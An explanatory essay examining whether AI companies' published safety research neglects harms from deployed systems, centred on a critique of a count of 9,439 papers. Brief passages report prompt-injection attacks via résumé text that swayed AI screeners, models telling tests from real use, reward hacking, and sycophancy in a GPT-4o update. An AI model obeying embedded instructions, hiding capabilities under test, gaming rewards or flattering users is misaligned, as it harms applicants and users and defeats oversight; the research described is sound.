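# Whether AI companies' safety research favours pre-deployment risks over real-world harms

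## What counts as research before release and research on harms in use

AI safety research is the study of how AI systems can cause harm and how to prevent it. Much of it comes from the companies that build leading systems, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which publish some of their results. Critics say the published work favours the period before release, when engineers train and test a system, and that the companies pay far less attention to what happens to people afterwards. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) makes this claim and supports it with a count of papers from five companies and six universities.

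Pre-deployment research is research done on a model's training, behaviour or capabilities before the model reaches users. Deployment-stage research examines what a released system does in use, using usage records, user studies, monitoring or incident reports. Downstream harm is damage to users, third parties or society from the use of a released system.

### A model's life, from training to correction

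The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the life of an AI system into six stages that often overlap, from collecting data to monitoring and updating the released product. For example, suppose a developer builds a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. A software firm turns the model into a tool that reads job applications and recommends whom to interview. A chain of shops then buys the tool and uses it on its applicants.

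The developer first trains the model by collecting and filtering an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the internet, and adjusting the model's numerical settings over weeks or months until it reproduces patterns in that text. At this step, safety researchers study what to leave out, such as private details or dangerous technical knowledge, and which prejudices remain in the text. If the text usually links some names with management and others with cleaning, the model may make the same association when it screens job applications.

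Alignment covers training and related methods meant to make a model behave as its developers or users intend. In one key technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the answers the raters approve of. For example, raters might mark down any assessment that mentions a candidate's ethnicity. Alignment researchers study how to make such methods work, including on tasks where people struggle to judge the answer. A well-aligned model can still cause harm downstream, because much depends on whose intentions it follows. If the shops tell a well-aligned hiring tool to reject anyone with a gap in employment, it will reject parents returning to work.

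An evaluation is a structured test of a model's capabilities, behaviour or risks. It is called first-party if the developer runs it and third-party if anyone else does. Bengio and colleagues define evaluations as assessments "before or after deployment". Before release, the developer in the example might check whether its model can write malware, how often it invents facts, and whether it rates the same application differently under different names.

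At release, the model becomes part of a system. ChatGPT, for instance, combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. Developers usually publish a system card, sometimes called a model card, that reports a new model's tests, risks and safeguards. Safety research at this step examines the safeguards around the model and whether they remain in place when other firms use it. Strauss and colleagues point out that protections in a developer's own app may be missing when another company connects to the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets pieces of software communicate. The software firm in the example connects this way, so the developer's tests of its own chatbot may be a poor guide to how the hiring tool behaves.

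Once the shops start using the tool, they generate usage data, also called telemetry, which records how people use a released system through conversations, logs and error reports, for example. Researchers can analyse these records, interview recruiters, or compare shops that have the tool with shops that do not. They may need several organisations to cooperate, because the software firm has the scores, the shops know who got the job, and the developer may see little more than the text that passes through its model.

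Monitoring means measuring a system while it operates. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, draws on three workshops and 87 papers to sort monitoring into six kinds. For the hiring tool, functionality monitoring would check whether it still ranks applicants as it did last spring, and operational monitoring would check whether the service keeps working during the Christmas rush. Human-factors monitoring would check whether recruiters still read the applications or just accept the tool's list. Security monitoring would detect applicants who write instructions to the AI in their CVs. Compliance monitoring would compare the tool's behaviour with employment law, and large-scale impacts monitoring would look for wider effects, such as the same people being rejected by every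 employer that uses the tool.

Problems found through monitoring should lead to corrections. The software firm can rewrite the tool's instructions, the developer can retrain the model, and the shops can stop using it. Rao and colleagues say such findings feed back into design and pre-release tests, so research on one model in use can become pre-deployment research on its successor. A late-2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes how developers combine protections in training, deployment and monitoring to limit the damage if any one of them fails.

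Research therefore doesn't always fall clearly before or after release. If the shops commission an audit before they switch on the tool, the audit comes before release for them but after release for the developer. University researchers often run laboratory tests on models that are already public. These studies come after release, but they use no usage data and follow the same methods as a developer's pre-release tests. Anyone who counts papers has to decide how to classify such studies, and sorting by date may give quite different totals from sorting by method.

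### What a bias test can reveal, and what only hiring can

The usual test for name bias takes one job application, makes a second copy under a different name, and compares the verdicts. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, did this with 14 language models and about 6,000 real US job postings. Each model saw 24,024 pairs of invented candidates, identical except that one had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black one, and answered "yes" or "no" to a first phone interview. The racial gap, in percentage points, is

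(share of White-named candidates with a yes − share of Black-named candidates with a yes) × 100.

With GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, only the White-named candidate got a yes in 953 of 24,024 pairs, and only the Black-named candidate in 443. Pairs with two identical answers don't affect the gap, so it was 510 pairs, or 2.12 percentage points. An earlier field experiment with applications to 108 large US companies had found a gap of 1.6 points. The 13 newer models showed either no significant gap or a preference for Black-named candidates, by up to 3.01 points.

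This is useful to know before the shops turn anyone away. The applications in each pair differ only in the name, so the name accounts for the difference in the verdicts. That is hard to establish from real applications because the candidates differ in many other ways. The test is also easy to repeat on each new version, which is necessary if the direction of the bias can reverse between generations of models.

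Researchers can also test the whole tool. For *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) built résumé screeners on four models and tested them on 210 résumés for 14 jobs. They asked for verdicts in six ways, including a yes or no, a score and a ranking. They found little or no bias based on candidates' names, but when a model compared two candidates, the order in which it received them significantly altered its choice. Instructions embedded in a résumé could also change the decision. These attacks succeeded about 96% of the time without clear rules on whose instructions counted, and less than 6% of the time with them. The researchers would have missed much of this if they had tested only the underlying model.

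However, these candidates were fictional, and in practice recruiters are involved between a model's approval and a job offer. Their effect is hard to predict. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Bogers, 2026) compared three ways of finding candidates on a real recruitment platform. The AI alone produced lists that were less fair by gender than those of recruiters searching by hand. The fairest lists came from recruiters who first worked through the AI's suggestions and then searched for themselves. A test of the AI alone would have supported the first finding but not revealed the second.

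Benchmarks cannot measure the later effects of using a system. *Better Together* (2025), for example, reports two recruitment experiments in which finalists selected with information from AI interviews passed their final interview about 20 percentage points more often than finalists selected from résumés. Research on systems in use will find benefits like this one as well as harms.

Applicants adapt too. Xu (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, simulated hiring in 24 occupations and found that candidates who used the same model as the screener were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people with human-written résumés. A name-swap test cannot detect this because it holds the writing constant. Xu found the effect in a simulation, so a developer could now check for it before release. But learning how many of the shops' applicants write with that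 model, and which do not, requires studying the people who apply.

Data from real hiring also show how many people are affected. A gap of 2.12 percentage points would mean about 212 fewer phone interviews for every 10,000 Black-named applicants if the tool behaves as it did in the test and recruiters follow it, but neither is safe to assume. Gao and colleagues note that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose software screens job applicants, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. The ruling did not decide the claims. To decide them, a court would need evidence about actual applicants, since a benchmark score for the underlying model would help but not be enough.

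### When a system is studied, and which harm

The harm discussed so far, an unfair rejection, is an everyday one. Much safety research instead concerns catastrophic risk, which is the risk of very large-scale harm, for example from AI-aided weapons or loss of control over AI systems. Whether research concerns catastrophic or everyday harm is separate from whether it takes place before or after release, and research exists in all four combinations, though the debate often equates "before release" with "catastrophic" and "after release" with "everyday".

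| | Everyday harm | Catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Before release** | Swapping names on job applications to check a hiring tool for bias | Testing whether a model could help a novice develop a biological weapon |
| **In use** | Comparing the candidates recruiters contact with and without AI suggestions | Tracing how state-linked groups use AI tools in real cyberattacks |

Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because biological tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. Monitoring for cyberattacks is harder to classify as research on catastrophic risk, since a single attack may do modest damage, but it counts because the same monitoring could give early warning of an attack on a power grid. Monitoring also matters for catastrophic risk because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so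 a dangerous capability can go unnoticed until after release.

The main surveys of this research use categories that don't match those in the table. Strauss and colleagues call bias a "deployment-stage" issue, although their definition includes bias in data, training and alignment, all of which a developer can study before release. A company that stopped publishing bias benchmarks would therefore appear to have cut back its research on deployment, even though it had dropped a kind of pre-release test.

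*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) counted only work on building systems unlikely to pose large-scale misuse or accident risks, and excluded work on systems already deployed. Its count still includes some work that also reduces harms in use, because its largest category is research on human feedback, which also makes today's chatbots less likely to insult people. Bengio and colleagues select research by type of harm, whether it takes place before or after release. Their 2026 report concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and omits bias and privacy, which the 2025 edition covered, but it discusses monitoring after release at length.

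The distinction affects which remedy would work. If everyday harms get too little attention before release, developers can write more tests. But more benchmarks will not help if too little research covers systems in use, because that research requires someone to share usage data.

### Four claims in one

The criticism of the companies contains at least four claims, and each could be true without the others.

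One question is what share of the companies' safety research deals with systems in use. The answer depends on how the borderline cases above are classified, whether one counts papers, citations, staff or money, and how much work stays private. Delaney and colleagues warn that companies have several reasons not to publish safety work, including protecting commercial advantage and keeping defences secret from attackers, so a count of papers is only an indirect measure of effort.

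Whether the imbalance is growing can depend on whether it is measured by the share of papers or the total number. If a company publishes 10 deployment-stage papers out of 40 in one year and 15 out of 100 a few years later, the share has fallen from 25% to 15%, but the number has risen by half.

If academics show much the same imbalance as companies, something common to the whole field may explain it, such as the ease of running benchmarks. The imbalance could still have different causes in each group, since academics mostly lack the usage data that companies hold.

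The claim about cause is the hardest to establish. Strauss and colleagues point to commercial incentives, but also to a philosophy of existential risk in which the danger lies in the model itself. Counting papers cannot separate the effects of the two. That would require evidence of how companies decide what to study and publish, or a case in which incentives changed and the research then changed too.

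"Neglect" means less research than there ought to be, so even a perfectly measured share of 10% would not show neglect unless someone had said what share would be enough. There is no particular reason to think an even split is right. One fix to a model before release can protect applicants at every employer that uses it, while a study of one chain of shops may hold only for that chain. But each employer has its own applicants and recruiters, and faults that arise at one employer need to be studied there. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists both system evaluations and downstream impact assessment as research areas, but people who accept both can still disagree about how to divide effort between them. Possible standards include the harms on record so far, the severity of harms that have not yet happened, and how much another study would teach.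 The first standard almost automatically favours everyday harms, because there is no record of a catastrophe that has not occurred.

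## The count of 9,439 papers by five companies and six universities

To measure the imbalance, Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. The papers come from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six US universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, the University of California, Berkeley, and the University of Washington). They date from January 2020 to March 2025, and 1,178 of them count as research on safety and reliability. The headline result is that only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' deal with high-risk matters such as medicine, misinformation and persuasion. The 4% figure is easy to misread because it counts papers by topic and its total includes more than a thousand company papers that have nothing to do with safety.

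The study first appeared in April 2025 as a working paper of the Social Science Research Council, a US research organisation. A preprint has the same method and tables, and the journal *IEEE Access* published the study in 2026. For the journal, Strauss and colleagues kept the number of papers and the end date, but in the abstract they changed "safety and reliability" to "risk and reliability" and described the companies as "frontier" companies. The journal abstract also links the decline in work on bias to commercial pressure and concern about existential risk, a link that counting papers cannot test. The same link appears in the working paper's abstract but not in the preprint's.

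### Collecting the papers

Most of the papers come from OpenAlex, an open database that records each author's institution. Strauss and colleagues searched its records of the eleven institutions' work for titles or abstracts containing at least one of eight terms: "language model", "large language model", "LLM", "GPT", "BERT", "transformer", "generative model" or "foundation model". (BERT is an early language model from Google, and a transformer is the design behind most language models today.) They kept articles, book chapters and preprints, dropped items such as editorials and corrections, and merged duplicates.

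These terms favour research on text. They may also match a few irrelevant papers, since "transformer" can mean a piece of electrical equipment, and they miss some relevant ones. A study of teenagers who use an AI companion app would not appear if its title and abstract mentioned only "chatbots".

OpenAlex had no papers from Anthropic and was missing some from OpenAI, so Strauss and colleagues gathered both companies' research from their websites and added the lists Delaney and colleagues had compiled. They counted everything the two companies published as research, including blog posts, but left out system cards, product announcements and posts that only repeated a paper. They did not gather research from Meta's website, and they say their sample probably understates the companies' influence as a result. The sample includes 64 Meta papers from just over five years, the same number as OpenAI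 and far fewer than Microsoft's 369.

"Google DeepMind" in this study means all of Google, and it accounts for 969 (63%) of the 1,527 company papers left after adjusting for shared authorship. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI together account for 12%. The percentages for "companies" therefore mostly reflect Google. Even if all 62 of Anthropic's papers had been about misinformation, the companies' 4% would have risen only to about 8%. The combined figure is little help in judging whether Anthropic or OpenAI neglects harms in use.

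### Sorting papers with a language model

Strauss and colleagues picked out the safety papers in two steps. They first kept any paper whose title or abstract contained a word from a long list, including "safety", "bias", "privacy", "risk", "control", "trust" and "evaluation". This removed about half. Many of the remaining papers would have had little to do with safety, since researchers who build a new model usually evaluate it. They then used an OpenAI language model to classify each remaining paper as safety research or not, which left the 1,178.

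The language model also put each safety paper into exactly one of eight categories, again from the title and abstract, and wrote a justification for its choice. The categories are:

- testing and evaluation
- alignment
- post-deployment risks and model traits
- ethics and bias
- interpretability and transparency, which covers research on how models reach their answers
- privacy and security
- policy and governance
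- multi-agent and agentic safety, which covers AI systems that act on their own or interact with each other

For 92 papers in the whole dataset there was no abstract, so the title had to be enough.

It is hard to know how accurate this sorting was. Strauss and colleagues report no comparison with human readers' judgement, and they identify the language model as o3-mini in one place, o4-mini in another and GPT-4o-mini in a third. Consistent mistakes would be more serious than random ones, which would mostly blur the differences between companies and universities. For example, if the model tended to file any paper with a benchmark under "testing", it would inflate that category for whichever group publishes more benchmarks.

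### Dividing a paper between its authors

Many AI papers have dozens of authors from several institutions. If each institution received full credit, a university would gain a whole paper whenever one of its students joined thirty engineers at Google. Strauss and colleagues therefore use fractional authorship, a counting rule that credits an institution with the share of a paper's authors who belong to it:

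credit for one paper = authors from the institution ÷ all authors of the paper

Each institution receives a share of a paper and its citations in proportion to its number of authors. Suppose a paper has ten authors and 100 citations, with six authors at Google, three at Stanford and one at a hospital. Google receives 0.6 of a paper and 60 citations, and Stanford receives 0.3 of a paper and 30 citations. The hospital's share is not counted because it is not one of the eleven institutions. Each author counts for only one institution, and all authors count equally, whatever their position in the list.

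This adjustment makes a large difference.

| | Companies, whole papers | Companies, adjusted | Universities, whole papers | Universities, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety papers | 383 | 255 | 795 | 438 |
| Other generative AI papers | 2,157 | 1,272 | 6,104 | 3,140 |
| Total | 2,540 | 1,527 | 6,899 | 3,578 |

The university count shrinks more, because university authors on average make up a smaller share of the authors on their papers. Strauss and colleagues label the middle row "All Generative AI", although it excludes the safety papers. Using 1,272 as the companies' total would overstate every percentage that follows.

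On the adjusted figures, safety research makes up about 16% of company papers and 12% of university papers, though the totals above put the companies' share nearer 17%. The dispute is about what kind of safety research the companies publish.

### Citations, and the growth of alignment and testing

The companies' papers had 119,845 citations and the universities' had 78,858, although the companies had fewer than half as many papers. Company papers averaged 78 citations, compared with 22 for university papers, and OpenAI's papers averaged 278. Google alone had more citations than the four most-cited universities combined. Among safety papers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each had more citations than any of the six universities.

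The companies' lead in citations doesn't come only from working on more popular topics. Strauss and colleagues used logistic regression, a statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, to estimate a paper's chance of being among the most-cited 1%. With the topic held constant, that chance was below 2% for a university paper and as much as 9% for a company paper.

Citations measure influence, though, and influence can depend on very few papers. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described how OpenAI used people's ratings to train its models. It had about 13,000 citations, but Strauss and colleagues acknowledge that it is missing from their data, which contain only an earlier version with no citation count. Adding it would raise OpenAI's total of 17,709 citations by almost three-quarters, and the total for all five companies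 by 11%. The omission weakens Strauss and colleagues' argument that alignment dominates company research, since the paper is a landmark in alignment.

Counting papers instead of citations removes most of the companies' lead in safety research. Only Google published more safety papers than any of the universities.

Testing and alignment are the companies' two largest categories on either measure. Strauss and colleagues compare the companies' output in 2020–2022 with their output in 2023–2025 and report a marked acceleration in both categories. The second period is nine months shorter, so the comparison if anything understates the growth. But comparing only two periods cannot show when the change began or whether it was steady. The comparison also uses numbers of papers, whereas showing that companies increasingly favour work before release would require each category's share of the papers,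 year by year.

Strauss and colleagues write that research on ethics and bias "now only receives attention from academic researchers". But in their chart of company research over the whole period, ethics and bias ranks fifth of the eight categories by number of papers and third by citations, so the claim can be true only of the latest years, if at all.

Some of the change may also reflect what companies choose to publish. The number of generative AI papers fell between 2023 and 2024 at several of the institutions, most steeply at Google, and Strauss and colleagues cite a *Financial Times* report that Google DeepMind was holding papers back for competitive reasons. However, output also fell at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, where that explanation hardly applies. The fall may instead be due to databases being slow to record recent papers. If Google did withhold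 some kinds of research more than others, the mix of its published papers would have changed even if its researchers' work had not.

### Where the 4% comes from

The headline figure comes from a keyword search for eight risk areas, not from the eight categories. Strauss and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of all the generative AI papers, including those outside safety. The table gives the results after the adjustment for authorship. The last column is the percentage of matching papers, for both groups together, that count as safety research.

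| Risk area | Some of the search terms | Company papers | University papers | Safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | hospital, clinician | 9 | 53 | 26% |
| Misinformation | disinformation, spam, phishing | 8 | 53 | 38% |
| Accuracy | hallucinations, factual error | 24 | 28 | 55% |
| Finance | finance, financial | 9 | 36 | 18% |
| Disclosure | model cards, audits | 7 | 15 | 85% |
| Behavioural | sycophancy, persuasion, addictive | 6 | 16 | 38% |
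| Commercial | marketing, hiring | 5 | 16 | 28% |
| Copyright | copyright law, data attribution | 2 | 3 | 94% |

(A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact, and sycophancy is excessive agreement with the user.)

Strauss and colleagues' figures and text contain some inconsistencies, but these don't change the main result. They give totals of 67 company papers out of 1,527 (4%) and 217 university papers out of 3,578 (6%). The columns add up to 70 and 220, probably because a few papers match more than one area. In the text, they mention 57 university papers on medicine, but the table has 53. They also say that universities outnumber companies "3 or 5 times" on medicine and misinformation, when the table implies about six times. In the working paper, they wrote that universities were neglecting many of these areas, which the preprint corrects to companies.

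The results differ considerably by area. On accuracy, 1.6% of company papers match (24 of 1,527), compared with 0.8% of university papers (28 of 3,578). This makes commercial sense, since customers dislike products that invent facts. Companies are also slightly ahead on disclosure and copyright, but seven papers and two papers are too few to conclude much.

The companies' overall shortfall comes entirely from medicine and misinformation. In the table's other six areas combined, the companies are marginally ahead, with 53 papers (3.5% of their output) to the universities' 114 (3.2%).

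At least part of the gap in medicine arises because the search covers whole universities, and Stanford, New York University and the University of Washington all have medical schools and hospitals. Their doctors write papers with "hospital" and "clinician" in the abstract. Software companies employ far fewer doctors, so one would expect them to publish less on medicine.

The gap in misinformation research is harder to explain away, because Google and Meta run some of the services on which false stories spread, so they have both the data and a reason to study the problem. But the count covers Meta worse than the other companies. If Meta published research on misinformation that OpenAlex missed, the true gap is smaller.

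The most worrying result is in the behavioural area, where Strauss and colleagues found just six company papers and 16 university papers, and none on addiction to chatbots or on the relationships people form with them. Unlike the 4%, this finding does not depend on the choice of a total, but it does depend on the search terms. The listed terms include "addictive" and "persuasive" but nothing like "companion", "attachment" or "loneliness", so the search could easily have missed a paper on emotional dependence. Strauss and colleagues also found only four papers on moderation and filtering, the systems around a model that catch harmful material. Two of the four concern Google's advertising business, and another concerns open-source software projects.

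### Topics are not studies of use

The eight risk areas are defined by topic, so a paper that mentions hallucinations or finance counts whether its authors examined a released product, tested an unreleased model or tested nothing. Only 18% of the papers on finance are safety research. The rest could include a paper on teaching a model to summarise financial reports, which would count as attention to a high-risk area.

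The behavioural terms include "reward hacking", where a model scores well in training without doing what its developers wanted. Researchers can study this without any users. Similarly, if a developer tested a model before release by swapping the names on job applications, its paper would count towards the commercial area if the abstract used the word "hiring". A study of a million real conversations might not be counted, because none of the search terms refers to usage data, monitoring or users.

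The 4% could therefore be too high or too low as an estimate of deployment-stage research. It tells us how often certain words appear.

The AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), a blog post summarising the researchers' own study, overstates the figure. It says that fewer than one in twenty company papers examine what happens once a system has real users, and that "fully 96%" of the companies' safety output is limited to pre-release concerns. The second statement cannot be right, because the 96% is the remaining 1,460 company papers, and the whole dataset contains only 255 company safety papers. Most of the 1,460 are ordinary research on generative AI, such as work on making models faster or more capable, and are not about harm.

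### The same figure for safety papers only

A fairer question is what share of the companies' safety papers fall in the eight areas. The last column of the table makes a rough answer possible. For each area, one multiplies the number of papers by the percentage that are safety research, then adds up the results and divides by the group's total of safety papers:

share = sum of (papers in area × safety percentage of area) ÷ all safety papers

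Accuracy, for example, contributes about 13 company papers (24 × 0.55). The eight areas together contribute 32 of the 255 company papers and 82 of the 438 university papers.

| | Companies | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all generative AI papers | 4% | 6% |
| Share of safety papers | 12% | 19% |
| Share of safety papers, without accuracy | 7% | 15% |
| Share of safety papers, without medicine and misinformation | 10% | 11% |

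By this calculation, about one in eight company safety papers deals with the areas that Strauss and colleagues consider high-risk, rather than the one in twenty-five that the headline figure suggests. The correction roughly triples both the companies' share and the universities', so the companies' share remains about a third lower than the universities'.

The calculation applies the same safety percentage to companies and universities in each area, since Strauss and colleagues give only one percentage per area. The true percentages may differ, because safety research makes up a larger part of company output overall, so a company paper on finance may be more likely to be a safety paper than a university one. The two groups together have about 114 safety papers in the risk areas, and the gap disappears if just ten of those counted as university papers are really company papers. The true difference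 is probably somewhat smaller than 12% against 19%, but working out how much smaller would require the paper-by-paper labels.

The lower rows of the table show how much the comparison depends on which risks are counted. When papers on accuracy are excluded, the companies' share is about half that of the universities. Companies have a strong commercial reason to study accuracy, so this result could be cited as evidence that they study the harms that annoy customers and avoid the rest. When medicine and misinformation are excluded instead, the two groups are almost level. This suggests that the companies' shortfall is limited to those two fields, in one of which universities have an obvious advantage.

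All of these percentages still describe topics. Strauss and colleagues come closest to counting studies of systems in use in a footnote on testing papers. They asked two language models, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7, how many of these papers dealt substantively with issues after release. By o3's definition, that meant work with real-world usage data, user studies or live monitoring, which is close to what deployment-stage research means here. The estimates were between 15% and 35%, and about the same for companies and universities.

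This estimate is very rough, because both language models left many papers unclassified, and Claude moved most of those to the pre-deployment side only when the researchers pressed it. Still, it bears more directly on the question than the 4% does, and the result is different. Companies and universities alike do most of their testing without data from real use. A substantial minority of testing does use such data, although Strauss and colleagues treat testing in general as research on models before release. If testing made up a third of the companies' safety papers, for example, the studies using such data would alone put between 5% and 12% of company safety research at the deployment stage.

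Two people could make a better estimate in a week or so by reading the abstracts of all the companies' safety papers and recording whether each study used data from a released system. The companies published 383 safety papers in this period, before the adjustment for authorship.

### One category per paper

Similar problems affect the eight categories behind the claim about alignment and testing. Some describe a method, such as testing, and others describe a subject, such as bias. A benchmark for racial bias in hiring fits both "testing" and "ethics and bias", but the language model could put it in only one. The paper would count towards the companies' focus on models before release under the first category, but as attention to deployment under the second.

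One of the categories that Strauss and colleagues defined for the language model is called "Alignment (Pre-Deployment)". Every paper in it therefore counts as research before release, even if its authors trained a model on complaints from real users. Most alignment research does take place before release, but the dataset is not evidence of this, because that assumption is built into the label.

The definition of "post-deployment risks and model traits" explicitly includes sycophancy, addictiveness and persuasiveness, but several papers on sycophancy and persuasion, including some fairly well-cited ones, ended up under alignment and other headings. Strauss and colleagues noticed this, so they searched for behavioural papers separately.

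The language model may not have made a mistake. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that human raters sometimes prefer a well-written flattering answer to a correct one, so training on their ratings can teach a model to flatter. The paper is about both training and a behaviour that affects millions of users. Because each paper gets only one category, a paper counted under alignment can't also be counted under post-deployment, and the post-deployment total understates the interest in its subjects.

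The AI Disclosures Project uses sycophancy to argue that the gap has consequences. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in spring 2025, users complained that it agreed with almost anything they said. OpenAI then admitted that it had no specific evaluations tracking sycophancy at deployment. It also said that it was researching related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but had not yet made this research part of its release process. If so, the problem was at least partly that OpenAI did not use its research. More papers on the subject would not necessarily have helped, and counting papers could not have revealed the problem.

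The only example that Strauss and colleagues' abstract gives of a deployment-stage issue losing attention is bias, but developers can study much of it before release. Strauss and colleagues also object that companies have begun to treat bias as a matter of the model's personality. That criticism may be fair, but it does not show that older bias research studied systems in use.

### What the dataset leaves out

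The count leaves out system cards, which contain much of what companies write about the safety of particular models. Strauss and colleagues note that these documents discuss persuasion, for example, a subject they find neglected in papers. Including system cards would probably have raised the companies' measured attention to some risk areas. It would also have added many pre-release tests, which might have widened the imbalance between the pre- and post-deployment stages. Excluding them is reasonable in a count of research papers, but a company may have written elsewhere about a risk that its papers don't mention.

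Strauss and colleagues selected the eleven institutions for their significant contributions to research, and all six universities are American. Their results may not hold for smaller AI companies, or for universities that are strongest in public health or social science, which might study how people use AI more than the technology itself.

The data end in March 2025, even in the journal version published in 2026, so they cannot show whether companies have since published more on how people use their systems.

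## Other counts of safety papers, by company and by conference

Four other teams have counted safety papers since 2024, but none measured what share of the companies' safety research examines systems in use. The closest figure comes from AI conferences, where company and university researchers publish side by side. Silva and Oduro (2026) found in *Whose Safety?* that under 1% of the safety papers at ten conferences drew on evidence from deployed systems. The share was only about 5% among papers on AI ethics, which they counted separately. If these figures are roughly right, research on systems in use is rare across the field and not just at companies.

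### Eighty papers from three companies

Delaney and colleagues counted papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They looked through the companies' websites, then searched an archive of preprints for papers with safety terms in the title and a first author at one of the companies. After reading titles and abstracts, they kept 80 papers. (Errors in their code had removed some relevant papers from an earlier version, which they corrected in September 2024.)

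They put each paper into whichever of 11 categories fitted best. Human feedback was the subject of 31 papers (39%), and 19 (24%) were on interpretability, or how models reach their answers. Ten (13%) were on robustness, meaning how well a model copes with unusual or hostile inputs, and nine (11%) were on safety evaluations. The other 11 papers were spread over five categories, and two categories were empty.

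The count excludes research on deployed systems by design, so these shares are not evidence that the companies neglect systems in use. The percentages would be the same if the three companies had published a hundred studies of their users in those years.

Delaney and colleagues' focus on large-scale risk also excluded some pre-release work on everyday harm. For example, they counted research on making a model forget dangerous knowledge, but not companies' published research on making it forget personal data.

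Even within the count's scope, a zero doesn't always mean that no research existed. The count found no papers on multi-agent safety, which concerns interactions between AI systems, but Google DeepMind has a multi-agent research team and had published tests of how well AI agents cooperate. Delaney and colleagues explain that their sample excluded such papers for reasons such as a first author at another institution or a title without the right keywords.

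With so few papers, one company's interests can also change how large a research area appears. Delaney and colleagues attribute 12 of 17 interpretability papers to Anthropic, although their results list 19 papers in that category. Without Anthropic's papers, interpretability would be a small category in this sample.

The count is more than two years old, and no later edition appears to exist, but a post on the forum LessWrong, *how much of ai labs research is safety*, covers the same three companies up to 2025. It includes 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, whose index begins only in 2023. A language model sorted them into safety, capabilities and other work by title alone. This method can help show how much safety research the companies publish, but not whether it concerns models before release or systems in use.

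### Lost skills and dependence on chatbots

In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the companies' own documents and the papers at leading AI conferences for two harms that can arise only when people use a system: addiction to chatbots and deskilling, the loss of skills that people stop practising because they leave the work to AI. They found very little about them in either source.

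The company documents cover 29 entries in seven model families from 2022 to 2025: OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, xAI's Grok and DeepSeek's models. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched for keywords, then read each passage to check that the keyword had the relevant meaning. They set a low bar, which a company could meet by discussing a harm, testing for it or stating an intention to reduce it.

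Discrimination and hate speech appeared from the beginning, as did violent, sexual and illegal content. Cyberattacks and weapons received more attention in the last two years. Most developers also discussed false statements. Deskilling, addiction and related harms to mental health received far less attention.

Some of the sources are long system cards, but those for Llama 4 and the first three versions of Grok are blog posts. A missing topic means less in these posts, because nobody would expect a short product announcement to cover every risk.

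Chalkidis and Søgaard searched the titles and abstracts of papers from the three main machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) and the language-technology conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Of the roughly 18,000 papers these conferences published in 2025, more than 2,000 matched the keywords for safety and 10 matched those for cognitive and mental health. Chalkidis and Søgaard found no papers on deskilling and two on addiction from 2022 to 2025.

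The ten papers are about 0.06% of the 18,000, but most of the 18,000 have nothing to do with any kind of harm. The ten are about 0.5% of the safety papers, which is still tiny.

The keyword list probably makes the number too low. For mental health it relies on general words such as "emotional" and "well-being". For deskilling it includes "deskill", "skill degradation" and "offload", and for addiction it includes "addiction", "dependence", "dopamine" and "over-reliance". It has no terms for loneliness, companionship, delusions, suicide or sycophancy, although Chalkidis and Søgaard discuss sycophancy as a contributor to addiction. A system card that reported tests for sycophancy could therefore be missed. For the conferences they used narrower terms, which they don't list in full, and there were too many papers to check the matches by hand. They say they care more about general trends than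 precise numbers. That is a reasonable defence here, because the true number would have to be twenty times higher to reach even a tenth of the safety papers.

However, the result applies only to technical AI conferences. A search of the conferences that Chalkidis and Søgaard chose would miss three studies of harm to users that they cite themselves. One, a study of doctors who became worse at colonoscopies after regularly using AI, appeared in a medical journal. Another, a survey mostly by Microsoft researchers of how AI affects office workers' critical thinking, appeared at CHI, a conference on how people use computers. The third, a four-week study of nearly 1,000 ChatGPT users by MIT researchers and OpenAI, is a preprint. Companies took part in the last two.

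### Who writes papers with whom

Researchers who study bias or privacy often call their field AI ethics rather than AI safety. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) examined whether researchers in the two fields work together.

They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, excluding NeurIPS and ICML for 2025. They kept papers that contained any of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. In a trial on papers they had labelled by hand, this filter let through 41% of irrelevant papers for safety and 56% for ethics. They therefore used a language model to remove papers mainly about other topics, which left 6,442. The trial suggests that counts based on keywords alone, such as Chalkidis and Søgaard's count for conferences, may include many irrelevant papers.

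Roytburg and Miller then scored each paper:

score = safety keywords ÷ (safety keywords + ethics keywords)

A score of 1 means purely safety and 0 means purely ethics. 2,874 papers were purely safety, 2,959 were purely ethics and 609 were mixed. Each author's score was calculated the same way from all of their papers.

Their best-known result is a homophily of 83.1%. Homophily is the tendency to associate with similar people, and here it measures links between co-authors:

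homophily = links between authors in the same field ÷ all links

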